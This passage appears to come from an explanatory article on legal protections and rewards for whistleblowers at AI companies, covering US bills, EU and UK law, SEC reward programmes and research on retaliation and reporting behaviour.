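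Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect AI employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, and it does not require that the danger threaten a minimum number of deaths. The Senate referred it to a committee, which had not voted on it by March 2026. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, and extended them to contractors. A broader bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, also includes whistleblower provisions.

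Sayidali and colleagues think all three get most things right. Each would protect people who reasonably believe what they report, even if they are wrong, and would cover both internal and external reports. Each would also stop employers from using contracts signed in advance to force these disputes into private arbitration. Transformer describes how Meta used an arbitration clause to stop Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, from promoting her critical book about the company.

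The defence bill is the most likely to pass, because Congress passes one every year. *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reported in mid-November that Congress was expected to take up the bill before the new members arrive in January. It wasn't clear whether the final text would include the amendment.

AI companies have not consistently supported whistleblower protection laws. The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and others had lobbied against bills with whistleblower protections, arguing that the protections could expose trade secrets. But Anthropic publicly supported SB 53, after criticising the whistleblower provisions of the bill Newsom had vetoed.

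### Europe and Britain

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive covers breaches of the AI Act, and in November 2025 the EU opened a secure online tool for reporting them. The directive protects contractors, job applicants and former employees as well as current staff. It doesn't protect people who report dangers that break no law, but fewer dangerous releases are lawful in Europe because the AI Act requires makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks to the public. An engineer who reasonably believes her company hasn't done so can report a breach, even if a court later disagrees.

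European law can also protect someone who goes to the press, which the American proposals mostly do not cover. According to the European appendix to OpenAI's policy, that person may qualify for protection if the authorities failed to act in time, if they reasonably see an imminent or manifest danger to the public, or if reporting to the authorities would expose them to retaliation. In practice, these rights mainly help people who work in Europe, and most staff at frontier companies work elsewhere.

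Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act of 1998 matters more for Google DeepMind's staff in London. It protects workers who report what they reasonably believe is a danger to someone's health or safety, even if no one has broken a law, as long as they also reasonably believe that reporting it is in the public interest. Tribunals can award unlimited compensation to a worker dismissed for such a report, which could be important to someone who has lost a large share grant.

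### How much protection is worth

All these laws work mainly by letting an employee sue after her employer has punished her. The engineer who has $4 million in unvested shares and sees a 25% chance of dismissal faces an expected loss of $1 million. If a new law gave her a 40% chance of winning a case, and she would recover three-quarters of what she lost after legal fees, her expected loss would fall to $700,000, which is an improvement but leaves most of the risk. The law would help her more if it deterred her employer from dismissing her.

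There is some evidence that workers report more when retaliation would cost them less money. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos found that workers filed more safety complaints after American states raised unemployment benefits. There is no comparable study of SB 53, which has been in force for less than a year.

Beri and Baker recommend both protection and rewards for AI whistleblowers, based partly on 30 well-known whistleblowing cases. They spent between 90 minutes and three hours researching each case, mostly from news stories and interviews. Money influenced some of the whistleblowers, though rewards were rarely available. Seventeen of the 30 (57%) clearly suffered retaliation. Three more may have, which would raise the share to 67%, but the information on them was incomplete. Whistleblowing harmed the careers of roughly half, and four people received death threats.

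Because these are famous cases, they could greatly overstate the risk to an ordinary employee. Suppose 1,000 employees each report a problem to their managers. The managers fix 900 of the problems and punish 5% of the people who raised them. They ignore the other 100 and punish 60% of the people who raised those. The overall rate of retaliation is 10.5%, but a researcher who starts from famous cases might see only the last 100 and find a rate of 60%.

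Beri and Baker acknowledge this problem. They also looked for information about colleagues who stayed quiet, but it was too patchy to publish. Their cases are better evidence about the order in which whistleblowers try reporting channels. Half first went to someone inside the organisation, but by their last report more than 80% had gone outside it.

Reporting to managers first may increase the risk of retaliation. AIWI cites figures that three-quarters of people who won SEC awards had first reported internally, and that 95% of retaliation cases the SEC documented involved people who had done so. The two figures probably describe different groups, since one covers award winners and the other covers victims of retaliation. If they described the same group, people who reported internally first would be about six times as likely to face retaliation. Part of any difference in risk is unavoidable,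 because an employer can't punish a report it doesn't know about.

### Whether internal systems reduce misconduct

The best evidence in favour of internal channels is *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020). Stubben and Welch analysed nearly two million internal reports by employees of more than 1,000 listed American companies. Companies whose staff used the system more later faced fewer lawsuits and government fines, and paid smaller amounts. The data came from NAVEX, the firm that now runs Anthropic's anonymous channel.

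This is evidence against the idea that many complaints mean a bad company. If reports mainly reflected misconduct, the companies with the most reports should have had the most legal trouble. But the study doesn't prove that the reports prevented anything. Managers who encourage staff to speak up may also be more honest and competent in other ways, so their companies might have faced fewer lawsuits even without a hotline.

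It is also uncertain whether the result applies to AI safety. Most reports to company hotlines are about problems such as harassment, theft and conflicts of interest, which managers can usually investigate and often want to stop. A report that a flagship model needs three more weeks of testing is different because acting on it is expensive. Lawsuits and fines are also a poor measure of harm in an industry where a reckless release may be legal.

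### Rewards for reporting

The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. Beri and Baker report that the programme brought in over $4 billion between 2010 and 2023. That total doesn't show whether rewards deter fraud. The SEC would have discovered some of the cases anyway, and deterring more fraud would leave less money to collect.

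Deterrence is hard to measure because the rewards became available across the whole country at once. *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (Berger and Lee, 2022) therefore compares companies that the new programme should have affected to different degrees. Some companies already faced a similar threat, because state pension funds owned their shares and state laws rewarded people who exposed fraud against the state, so the programme should have changed less for them. Compared with these companies, the others became 12% to 22% less likely to commit accounting fraud after the programme began. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but this is fairly good evidence that rewards prevent some misconduct as well as exposing it.

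Critics worry that employees will skip the internal channel and let a problem grow while they wait for a bigger reward. Three-quarters of SEC award winners had reported internally first, which is somewhat reassuring, though people who didn't win awards may have behaved differently. The SEC's rules also reduce the temptation. If an employee reports internally and then goes to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC treats her report as made on the date she reported internally. Using her company's reporting system can increase her award. A reward program for AI whistleblowers could copy both rules.

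A larger problem is that rewards of this kind depend on fines. The engineer who reported the explosives risk would receive nothing, because the release was lawful and the company could not be fined for it. If a company did break SB 53, the maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation. The act offers no reward, but even a 30% share would be at most $300,000 per violation, which would do little to compensate someone who risks losing $4 million in unvested shares.

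By contrast, if a company misled its investors about safety and paid a $100 million penalty, the person who reported it could receive between $10 million and $30 million. Employees therefore have much more reason to report that a company deceived its shareholders than that it endangered the public. Some could report a safety problem as a securities problem, and Transformer suggests that existing financial laws may protect more AI staff than they realise. But this works only if the company told investors something false or misleading, not if it was frank about taking a risk.

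Regulators could instead pay a fixed sum for information about a serious danger, whether or not anyone pays a fine. But someone would have to decide which dangers were serious, on a much weaker basis than a court judgment.

### Leaks and false alarms

Companies have good reasons to worry about leaks. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a law protecting every disclosure about a frontier model would let a rival hire an engineer and learn how the model works. A public warning might also describe a dangerous capability in enough detail for someone to reproduce it. OpenAI cites national security as a reason to keep forbidding current and former staff from revealing trade secrets, except where the law protects the disclosure.

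The usual answer is to protect confidential reports to the government more strongly than statements to the public. Federal law already does this for trade secrets. An employee can disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer if her only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected breach of law. That rule wouldn't cover the engineer in the example either, because she suspects no breach. A new law would need to protect her from a lawsuit over trade secrets as well as protect her job.

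An official who receives a report also has to understand it. Without a dedicated AI whistleblower office, an engineer might have to send a highly technical warning to a hotline designed for wage complaints. Beri and Baker argue that such an office would need enough staff and money to sort through its tips, and the Institute for Law & AI suggests giving the job to an agency that already handles sensitive information about AI.

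Restricting protection to official channels also has a drawback, because safety staff often need to talk to outside evaluators such as METR, which is neither a regulator nor part of the company. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026 said that some of the accusations against them concerned such conversations. Most whistleblower laws wouldn't clearly cover these conversations, so employees depend heavily on their company's own rules.

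False reports are less of a concern than they might seem. Nearly all these laws and policies require good faith or a reasonable belief, so they don't protect someone who knowingly lies. Rewards also don't seem to lead to many meritless lawsuits. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) found that when court rulings increased the likely rewards under the False Claims Act, people filed more cases, and the government joined or companies settled a larger share of them.

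Submitting a tip costs less than filing a lawsuit, so tip programs attract more weak claims. The SEC received nearly 25,000 tips in its 2024 fiscal year, more than half from two people, and gave awards to 47 individuals. An AI office would have to expect a similar pattern on a smaller scale.

Honestly mistaken reports would be harder to deal with than deliberately false ones. An engineer may see one alarming test result without knowing that another team has already explained it. AIWI's Third Opinion service lets people in this position put questions to independent experts anonymously and without revealing confidential information. If the experts think the result is harmless, the engineer can drop the matter before accusing anyone or risking her job.
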